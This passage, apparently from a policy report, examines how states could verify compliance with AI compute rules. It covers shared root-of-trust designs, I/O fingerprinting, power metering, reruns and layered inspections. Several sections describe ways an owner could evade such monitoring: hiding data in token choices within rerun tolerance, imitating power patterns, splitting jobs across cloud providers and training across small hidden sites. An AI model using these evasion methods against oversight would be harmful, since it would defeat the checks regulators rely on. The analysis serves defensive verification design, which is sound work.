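A shared design reduces duplicate testing. The NCC Group, a security company, found 26 vulnerabilities when it examined Caliptra in 2023, and the project's developers fixed them before the report came out. If AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had each designed their own root of trust, each design would have needed a similar examination. Bryankel says the project publishes its test results with each release and has outside firms check the design mathematically.

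The disadvantage is that a flaw the testers miss will reach every chip with the design. Suppose that a team of testers can either examine one shared design thoroughly or divide its time among five. Thorough testing leaves a 5% chance of a serious undiscovered flaw, while the divided effort leaves a 20% chance in each design. The five makers have equal shares of the market, and their flaws are independent:

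| | One shared design | Five separate designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of chips with a serious flaw | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that at least one maker's chips have one | 5% | 67% |
| Chance that every maker's chips have one | 5% | 0.03% |

The better arrangement depends on the rule's purpose. A smuggler who wants 10,000 unrestricted chips can choose which kind to buy and needs only one vulnerable kind, so the 67% figure matters most, which favours the shared design. A treaty partner might worry more about losing sight of all its rival's chips at once, which is much less likely with separate designs.

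A flaw in a shared design is also harder to deal with once it is discovered. If only one maker's chips have a flaw, a regulator can refuse reports from those chips until their owners install a fix. If every maker's chips have the same flaw and a firmware update can't fix it, the regulator would have to reject nearly all the world's accelerators or, as it probably would, accept reports it knew to be unreliable.

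Real designs are less separate than the example assumes, since makers often use the same factories and may buy circuits from the same suppliers. Makers that share Caliptra still need some separate testing, because each has to connect it to the rest of the chip, and a mistake there could let firmware run without Caliptra measuring it. Makers must pass an audit before they can advertise that a product uses Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra™️ Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*.

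A sensible compromise would be to agree on what the claims mean and on the protocol for requesting them, but allow at least two or three independent designs to implement it. A flaw in one design would then affect only part of the stock, while the verifier could use the same software for every chip. A mistake in the protocol would still affect every chip, but a protocol is much smaller than a chip design and easier to examine.

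### Why a rival state might refuse the chip

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a device). About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 to Chinese customers (CTV News).

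The regulator's statement, in the translation published by TRT World (2025), refers to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips. It adds that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The summons requested explanations and documents, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

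The regulator's reasons don't establish that the H20 has a backdoor, because a proposal by lawmakers is not evidence that a chip already contains a tracker. But outsiders can't confirm Nvidia's denial either, because the design is closed. If American law required a location check or an off-switch, Nvidia could no longer make the same denial. It could only argue that the function was limited to its stated purpose, which China couldn't verify. An American regulator would have the same problem with a closed mechanism from Huawei.

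Such suspicion has a precedent in the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency promoted the chip as a way to make communications more secure, but it contained a backdoor that gave officials access to private data. CNAS cites the case as a warning to anyone designing governance mechanisms.

Petrie and colleagues hope to avoid this suspicion by making flexHEG's whole design open and letting every government involved monitor the supply chain. In their design, the part that detects tampering and disables the chip is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Enforcement is also optional, so a state that would refuse a foreign off-switch might still accept chips that only report.

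*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that states could verify compliance with rules about data centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines hardware built only for verification with a data centre that both sides have checked and that can examine evidence without revealing secrets. Such a centre could also translate reports from rival makers' chips without either side having to give the other its firmware details.

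Engineers from rival countries already work together on the formats. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Huawei helped write the IETF architecture. Control of the shared components is more one-sided. According to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can use the design or contribute to it, but a committee of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese maker could inspect Caliptra and build it into a chip, but four American companies would decide any major changes. China might prefer to copy the design and maintain its own version, and the verifier would then have two designs to test.

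### What an open design doesn't prove

Inspectors can read Caliptra's published code to look for mistakes and hidden functions in the design. If the firmware is open and its build process gives the same result every time, they can also build it themselves and compare its fingerprint with the one a chip reports. But a match proves little if the chip that signed the report doesn't follow the published design.

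The published code describes circuits. Engineers turn that description into a physical layout, which a factory turns into silicon. Somebody could add or change a circuit at either stage. Caliptra's specification leaves the factory integration, physical countermeasures and analogue circuits to others. The CHIPS Alliance slides show the permanent fuses and the source of random noise in a wrapper around the core. If a maker supplied a noise source whose output it could predict, it might easily guess some of the chip's supposedly random secrets, even if the published code was sound.

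Scans of finished chips could reveal an altered circuit, but not whether someone had stolen a copy of a chip's secrets. Caliptra's specification treats security during manufacturing as critical but outside its scope, so, as with flexHEG's enclosures, rival states would need to supervise the step that creates those secrets.

Caliptra is also a tiny part of an accelerator, most of which would remain closed. A hidden circuit elsewhere might let the maker stop the chip remotely without involving Caliptra. To rule that out, a foreign government would have to inspect billions of transistors whose design the maker regards as a trade secret.

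## Can checks from outside the chip cover every kind of hardware?

A government that can't look inside a foreign accelerator can still observe its inputs and outputs. Every accelerator, whoever made it, draws electricity, exchanges data with other machines and produces results that a verifier can compare with what the owner reports. A verifier that measures these things needs much less help from the chip's maker.

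Outside checks could also start sooner, because they don't have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. Harack and colleagues think separate verification devices might need only several months of focused work, partly because they don't require the most advanced factories. But the chips' owner has to let somebody install the devices, so they are much better suited to enforcing a treaty or a domestic rule than to finding smuggled chips.

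### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre's accelerators and the outside world. It computes digital fingerprints of the data passing through and sends only those to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data.

Later, the verifier can pick any fingerprint and ask for the data behind it. The owner sends the data to a secure facility, which runs the same questions through the declared AI model and checks that the answers produce the recorded fingerprint. The owner can't substitute a different record, because its fingerprint wouldn't match. If many checks succeed and the declared work accounts for most of the cluster's time, the owner had little capacity left for secret work.

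The fingerprints usually reveal nothing about what a message contains, but very short messages are an exception. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each fingerprint covered one token in an otherwise predictable message, the verifier could compute the fingerprints of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing one fingerprint for every 100 messages.

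Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because each can check them with optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the owner can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving. The verifier can check the owner's components in the same way.

An owner might also hide a message in how the traffic is sent, for example in the choice of connection numbers or in tiny delays. The device therefore overwrites any field the owner could choose freely and releases the data on a fixed schedule. If a field must be unpredictable for security reasons, each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

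Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs answering customers at full capacity would store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The verifier would store 200 petabytes of fingerprints. Both storage estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every token travels in its own message with about 200 bytes of overhead.

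The complete device exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The cluster in the example would send 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other groups have built equipment that cleans traffic in similar ways at 100 gigabits a second, so the speed problem is probably solvable. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want security specialists to attack it.

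This method covers accelerators from any maker, because almost every data centre connects to the outside world over an Ethernet network. The device doesn't stop the owner from running a secret job inside the building, but it makes the results hard to get out. An owner who secretly trained a better model could keep it in the building and use it to answer customers, but its answers wouldn't match the declared model's. A result as short as "yes" or "no" could probably still get out. The method also fails if the building has another way to communicate, such as a hidden radio or signals on the power line.

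### Watching or limiting the links inside

To see what the accelerators are computing, a verifier would have to record the traffic between them, and how hard that is depends partly on the maker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the fastest links are often proprietary, so adding a recorder would require redesigning some of the machine's most advanced parts. These links carry terabytes a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive within seconds, so a recorder could keep only a random sample. Links between servers are slower and more standardised, but recording them would reveal less. On a wafer-scale chip, much of the traffic never leaves the wafer, so an external recorder would miss it.

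Even with good recordings, nobody has worked out how to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

Limiting the traffic is simpler than interpreting it, and the limit doesn't have to be built into the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 accelerators whose only outside connection is fast enough to carry text but too slow for training updates.

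A group of 128 accelerators that each produced 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of data per token, would need a connection of about 51 megabytes a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces updates of about 2 terabytes. Sending one update over that connection would take about 11 hours, and ordinary training exchanges updates many thousands of times.

Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Inspectors would, however, need physical access to the machines. Training methods that exchange updates less often or compress them would weaken the limit.

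The verifier would also have to limit each group's total computing power instead of its number of chips, because 128 Cerebras WSE-3 wafers could match about 16,000 H100s and train a large model without using the slow connection.

### Measuring power

Electricity meters also work on any accelerator, and their readings contain no code or data. Baker and colleagues would attach one to the power supply of each server, or use fewer meters and accept less precision. Tamper-evident packaging and cameras would protect them. The meters would show how many hours the accelerators had been running, and the verifier would compare that with the hours needed for the declared work:

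hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and truthfully declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations. How much of the time this explains depends on the utilisation that the verifier assumes:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours accounted for | Share of the total |
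|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 million | 97% |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 78% |
| 60% | 4.7 million | 65% |

The running hours would be the same whether the company worked at about 40% and did nothing else, or worked at 50%, finished early and spent the other 1.6 million chip-hours on a secret job.

According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software, and training commonly reaches about 50%. A cautious verifier would assume a high figure, but then an honest company with inefficient software couldn't account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies improve their software, which would mean giving technical help to a rival.

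This uncertainty matters more as clusters grow. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 22% equals 22,000 chips, which could reach the European threshold in about 13 days.

The verifier could also estimate operations directly from the amount of power used, or compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think that telling kinds of work apart by power use would probably be difficult if the adversary were a state. It might become feasible if the owner gave the verifier temporary access to its code, because the verifier could then collect readings from known jobs. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might be able to do the declared work in less time while imitating its expected power pattern.

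Differences in hardware make all these estimates harder. AMD's Helios rack can perform about twice as many 4-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones. If it drew similar power in both cases, the same power reading would fit two operation counts, one twice the other.

The verifier also needs to know each chip's true peak speed, and a chipmaker helping the owner could understate it. If a chip were secretly 25% faster than its specification, the declared work would take only 80% of the expected time, leaving a fifth of the chip's time for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or taking some apart to examine their circuits. Their power scheme is still a proposal, and its sensors and utilisation estimates need further research.

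### Rerunning a sample of the work

A meter can't show whether the declared work actually happened. To check that, a verifier can repeat some of it on trusted machines.

During training, the company saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the verifier a fingerprint of each. The verifier later picks some intervals at random. The trusted machines load the model from the start of an interval, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the copy saved at the end of that interval. For a chatbot, they would regenerate a random sample of its answers.

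Rerunning 1% of a 29-day job on 10,000 accelerators would take 100 similar accelerators another 29 days. The expense is modest, but the trusted machines need the company's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the machines while the owner controls the room around them and limits what can leave, perhaps to a pass or fail result. Scher and Thiergart call such a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order".

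A matching result shows that the declared steps lead to the declared model, but the company may still have declared a false history. For example, it could join the first half of one training run to the second half of another. Only the interval at the join would be false, so a verifier that reran 10 of 1,000 intervals would have a 1% chance of finding it. A test that needs little compute could be run on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters, and would be much more likely to reveal the join.

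Baker and colleagues describe other defences, such as putting the training data in a verifiably random order so that the company can't arrange it to produce a model prepared in advance. This is hard to apply when the model generates its own training data as it learns. Researchers have done only limited testing of such defences, and someone may find a new way to falsify a training history.

### Why two honest chips can disagree

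Rerunning work on a different chip may not reproduce the result exactly. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of the calculations can affect the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Near 100 million, this format can represent only every eighth whole number, so rounding the sum in the first line removes the 1. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

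Accelerators add up long lists of numbers, and different designs split these lists in different ways. Even the same chip may change the order of addition when it handles a different number of requests at once. Because of rounding, a different order can change the total, usually by a tiny amount. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can build up.

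The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close to its own, and a dishonest owner can use that tolerance to hide a false declaration. Suppose honest reruns differ by up to 1 unit on the same kind of chip and by up to 5 on a different kind. A false declaration that changes the result by 3 units would fail a check on the same kind of chip but pass one on a different kind.

An owner could also use the tolerance to get secret data past a traffic recorder. When the check would accept any of several tokens, the choice between them can encode part of a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate of this problem on 2025 experiments by Rinberg and colleagues on checking a language model's answers. For one model, an owner could hide about 0.1 bits per token without failing the check, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token without a check.

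Even after that large reduction, a big cluster could still leak a lot of data because it produces so many tokens. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the owner controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity. By comparison, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faking hardware failures to send signals would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

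### Checking results on other hardware

One remedy is to remove the differences. Cankaya and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that many fast systems already give identical answers when the chip, the software and the number of requests handled together are the same. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software whose results don't depend on how many requests the chip handles at once, supposedly with little loss of speed. If owners recorded these conditions, a verifier with the same kind of chip could require an exact match.

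This kind of check works across makers only if the verifier has a trusted machine of each kind. The verifier could buy Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but it would probably have to get TPUs from Google, which might also be the company under investigation. A maker could build a chip that recognises a check and gives the answer the owner wants. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the verifier could use an untrusted chip safely by controlling all the information that reaches it.

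Alternatively, the owner could convert its program to run on hardware the verifier already trusts. The rounding differences would return, so the verifier would have to tolerate some disagreement, but it could still catch a chip that produced very different results during checks.

The verifier could also simulate the owner's chip in software, including how it rounds numbers. According to Cankaya and colleagues, researchers have done this for individual tensor cores, the circuits in Nvidia's chips that multiply tables of numbers, but somebody would have to extend the method to whole AI models. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using it. If that meant 10,000 times the running time, checking one minute of one accelerator's work would take about a week. A verifier might use converted programs for most checks and simulate only a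 few short calculations when the results were disputed.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues don't expect any one method to be reliable enough by itself. After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, they proposed six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | Main weakness | Does the make of the chip matter? |
|---|---|---|
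| Security features on the chip | The owner may defeat them, or the maker may be untrustworthy | Yes |
| Recorders on network links | Analysis of the recordings is an unsolved problem | Yes for links between chips, much less at the data centre's edge |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Wide margins of error | Yes, for peak speed and exact results |
| Whistleblowers | A small, loyal group may stay silent | Hardly |
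| Interviews with staff | People may lie convincingly | Hardly |
| National intelligence | Other countries may not be able to check the findings | Hardly |

The last three layers rely mainly on people, so they can cover a Huawei chip or a wafer-scale chip about as well as an H100. Baker and colleagues consider these layers the quickest to set up. They suggest that staff regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that an employer couldn't tell which visitor had reported something.

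Each layer has to check whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared machines did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared machines. A dishonest owner will cheat wherever detection is least likely. If the chances of detecting these four kinds of cheating are 95%, 90%, 60% and 90%, the system has roughly a 60% chance of catching that owner, however good the other three checks are.

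The layers can make up for each other's weaknesses. A rerun may confirm a declared job but miss a second, secret one, while the power meters would show that the accelerators had run for longer than the declared job needed. An owner who wanted to alter the meters would need technicians, any of whom might report it. If 50 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%, compared with about 10% if only five people knew.

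OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. However, a state could give the secret part of a project to a few carefully chosen people. AI systems may also take over more of the work, and Baker and colleagues expect this automation to make the verification layers that rely on people less effective.

### When several layers fail together

Suppose that three layers each miss 20% of violations. If their failures were independent, all three would miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time:

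0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

But suppose that in 10% of cases a state can defeat all three layers at once, perhaps because it controls the building, the guards and the staff. In the other 90%, each layer fails independently about 11% of the time, so each still misses 20% of violations overall. All three then miss the same violation about 10% of the time, roughly 13 times the 0.8% expected if their failures were fully independent. Adding more layers with the same weakness would not reduce this below 10%.

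Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is more plausible for some pairs than for others. A foreign intelligence agency doesn't depend on the owner's guards, but meters and network recorders in the same building may both depend on them. Analysis of recordings and reruns of declared work might also use the same trusted machines, and someone who compromised them could falsify both results.

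Harack and colleagues propose two technical systems that could run in parallel, one using the confidential computing features already on some chips and the other using new network devices. They describe the systems as independent because the evidence comes from different hardware. But both send their evidence to a neutral data centre that all sides have inspected, so a successful attack on that data centre could undermine both.

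Extra layers of checks also produce more false alarms, as extra sensors in an enclosure do. If three layers each wrongly flagged 5% of honest owners in a year, and their errors were independent, about 14% of honest owners would be flagged at least once that year.

### What existing hardware can verify

Harack and colleagues write that "many AI agreements could be implemented verifiably today", and that some need only existing hardware. Their own ratings show which kinds of agreement they mean:

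| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
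| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The claim is therefore strongest for agreements that don't require anyone to check what an accelerator has computed. Even sharing chips gets a "yes" only if the sending state can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. A limit on training, which many on-chip mechanisms are meant to enforce, gets a "no" today.

The system based on confidential computing could arrive sooner than the network devices because some leading chips already have the necessary features. But it wouldn't cover older chips or chips from makers that don't offer those features. TEE.fail also showed that an owner with physical access could forge some of the evidence. Harack and colleagues want more research into how well confidential computing resists very sophisticated attacks.

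To prevent physical attacks, they assume that both sides inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. They also want the system to work if companies can train large models across many small data centres, and if armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. Inspectors might then need access to many more sites than a few well-known data centres.

The number of inspectors needed depends mainly on whether they examine every server. The world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would fill about 2.5 million servers, with eight chips in each. If a team of two examined 20 servers a day for 220 days a year, checking every server once a year would take about 570 teams, or more than 1,100 people. Checking a random sample of 300 servers at each of 1,000 sites would take fewer than 70 teams. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night at each of those sites would take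 about 5,000 people, so most of the continuous monitoring would have to rely on cameras and seals.

Owners would also have to give up some secrecy. Inspectors would learn where the machines are and how they are laid out, and the neutral data centre would process the actual models, code and data. The design aims to release only the results of the checks, but a successful break-in could expose several countries' most valuable models at once. Armed forces may find even revealing a location unacceptable. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive sites, and studying data centres in containers that could move to undisclosed places while still being monitored.

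Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. This would work for chips from any maker, but it would show only where the declared chips are, not what they compute.

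## Can a rule be avoided without attacking a chip?

An owner can avoid a rule without tampering with a chip by using compute that the rule doesn't cover. The owner might buy chips that have no governance mechanism, buy from a maker outside the regime, rent computing power abroad, or split a large job across several small sites. These options become more attractive as the mechanisms become harder to defeat.

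### Chips without a mechanism

Very few accelerators have a mechanism that a verifier can check, so the simplest way around a rule is to buy ordinary accelerators. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate that more than 1 million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. That is about nine times the US officials' estimate for smuggled restricted chips, but the two figures cover different products.

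A mechanism on data-centre accelerators would also miss gaming cards. According to *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, a project called Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, some in consumer gaming machines. The model was small, but a regulator that wanted to stop people from training models this way would have to deal with a huge number of ordinary owners.

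### Chips made outside the regime

A state that makes its own accelerators has less need to smuggle them. China's main maker is Huawei, which has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. Chinese factories may be able to make far fewer. Any estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 has to separate newly made chips from this stock, because sales of accelerators that use the TSMC chips could make domestic production look larger than it is.

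Chinese factories face two limits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which Koopmanschap and Barten say only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Huawei has to replace both or use what it has stockpiled.

Even so, Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds that Chinese developers increasingly use Huawei's chips for training alongside Nvidia's, which still dominate. For more than 40% of the models it examined, there was no public sign of which chips were used for training, so Huawei's true share could be quite different.

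A developer with slower chips can still exceed a fixed compute limit by using more of them. If a Huawei chip were half as fast as an H100, 20,000 of them would reach the European threshold in the same 29 days as 10,000 H100s. Chip speed matters more to a developer that wants to keep up with the largest American training runs.

### Rented compute

A company that rents accelerators in another country never has to own or move a chip. A large rental wouldn't look suspicious in itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

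Cloud companies could check who their customers are. A 2023 US order required this for foreign customers, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several providers or countries. He describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold. Reaching the European threshold takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. If each provider raised a warning at half of that, a customer who split the job equally among three providers would use 2.3 million hours at each and trigger no warning. To detect the split, someone would have to combine the three providers' records and match them to the same customer, who might have used a different name at each.

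Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but it is less accurate when a job spans several providers.

The chip shortage makes it somewhat harder to avoid a rule by renting accelerators discreetly. CNAS (2026) reported in May that American AI companies can't get enough chips because demand has grown faster than efficiency. Anyone who wants to rent 10,000 accelerators has to compete with those companies.

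### Fixed sets of chips

An owner might leave a limit on chip-to-chip links intact and still train a large model. In RAND's 2024 version of such a limit, called a fixed set, chips could check one another's signed identities at start-up and open their fast links only to chips authorised in advance. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests making fixed sets or a bandwidth cap a condition of export.

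The proposal assumes that all the chips training a large model need fast links to one another. That is true of standard training, in which groups of chips work on different data and combine their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years over connections of 60 megabits a second.

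DiLoCo, a 2023 method, weakens that assumption. Each group trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without contacting the others, then sends the total change in its copy to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes from all the groups, updates a shared model and sends it back. This cuts the data exchanged by a factor of 500, with a small loss of performance. Later versions also round each number to 4 bits and send the changes in pieces while training continues.

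Suppose each fixed set has 128 H100s and the outside connection of 51 megabytes a second from the previous section. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one update is 200 gigabytes and takes about 65 minutes to send. A training step of a million tokens takes the set about 12 seconds, since training requires roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Sending an update after every step would make training more than 300 times slower. But at 4 bits per parameter, an update takes 16 minutes to send and 16 to receive. A set that exchanged updates every 40 minutes, or about every 200 steps, could keep computing while it sent and received them.

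A regulator could respond with a tighter limit. Most of the 51 megabytes is overhead from sending each token in its own message, so a text service that put many tokens in each message might need only a fiftieth as much. Under that limit, each update would take more than 13 hours in each direction, and the sets would have to train alone for over 8,000 steps at a time, far more than the 500 steps of the original method. But the tighter limit would obstruct honest customers whose models handle images or video.

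Smaller sets might also help, because DiLoCo needs each group to hold a full copy of the model. Pluralis avoids this requirement by dividing the model among machines and compressing the data they exchange by up to 100 times, but it has trained only models of about 8 billion parameters.

### How far low-communication training has come

The largest published runs of this kind are still far smaller than the largest conventional ones. The operation counts here use the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, except for Grok 4, where the figure follows from Epoch's estimates:

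| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 5-billion-parameter test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Grok 4 (conventional) | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run that anybody could join over ordinary internet links. The resulting model was broadly competitive with older models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. 0G Labs (2026) claims that in July 2025 it trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over connections of 1 gigabit a second. The claim comes from a press release and lacks independent confirmation, and a parameter count alone doesn't show how much training the model received.

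The efficiency lost depends on the number of groups. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as one group. By the same reasoning, 78 sets of 128 chips would need about 2.3 times as much, and the 29-day run would take 68 days.

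Google's more recent results look better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters on eight groups of chips that didn't wait for one another. Training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and the model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for standard training. Scores were similarly close for models of up to 9 billion parameters. This method can still waste some compute even when test scores are close, and nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of the largest models.

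Epoch estimated in December 2025 that internet-based runs were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the largest conventional runs. It doubts that the internet-based runs will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. They are much closer to the European threshold, which Covenant-72B fell short of by a factor of 21, or about one year's growth at the 20-fold rate.

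Epoch's doubt also applies less to a state or a large company that already owns the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes decentralised training, which uses compute contributed by a community, from distributed training across data centres under common control. In slides on that paper, Kryś, Sharma and Egan name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. A government trying to evade a treaty would probably also spread training across several sites, but use smaller ones.

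Distributed training would still require the chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, conclude that it could let Europe combine clusters too small to train the most advanced models, but would not increase Europe's stock of chips, which they estimate at about 123,000 H100 equivalents.

Some of these runs have mixed different accelerators. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two generations of Google's TPUs, with four groups on each. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers also added random delays. Because the groups didn't wait for each other, the chips spent all their time working instead of 84% of it, and the model still matched one trained with waiting. Pluralis's run mixed many GPU models. Neither result shows that chips from rival makers can train one large model together, but the groups exchange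 only the model's parameters, so they don't need the same kind of chip or link. An owner might therefore pair covered GPUs with accelerators that no verifier can read.

### Finding hidden sites

Dividing work among sites helps an evader only if some of the sites go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement of a treaty will fail first at detecting sites, because as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will take less compute to train and the treaty will have to cover smaller and smaller clusters.

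They think control of declared chips would still work after this change. Every chip would be in a monitored building, where inspectors would watch each one and could cut the power if they couldn't resolve their doubts. Control of new chips would still work too, because governments could follow each one from the factory to a monitored building or, at worst, halt production. The cost of both would rise as more people became able to break the rules.

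Hidden sites, by contrast, are harder to recognise the smaller they are. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same rooftop units as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits inside a 12-metre container. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out from electricity records, because the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

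Whether satellites see enough depends on the rule. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed for an H100 earlier, a single site would reach those limits in these times:

| Site, in H100 equivalents | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
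| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP looks enforceable against any single site, because a site small enough to avoid satellite detection would need about eight years to reach that total. But a site with a tenth of the detectable power could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so a ban at that level does not look enforceable.

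Several small sites could also work together. Ten sites of 1,000 accelerators, joined by low-communication training, would complete the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations of useful training in about 45 days if the efficiency loss follows Epoch's pattern. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. This is one reason they would track chips and their supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret buildings.

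The 10-megawatt figure rests on only one open study, in which Joshua Clymer's software found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real boundary could be well under 10. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than an open study can. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

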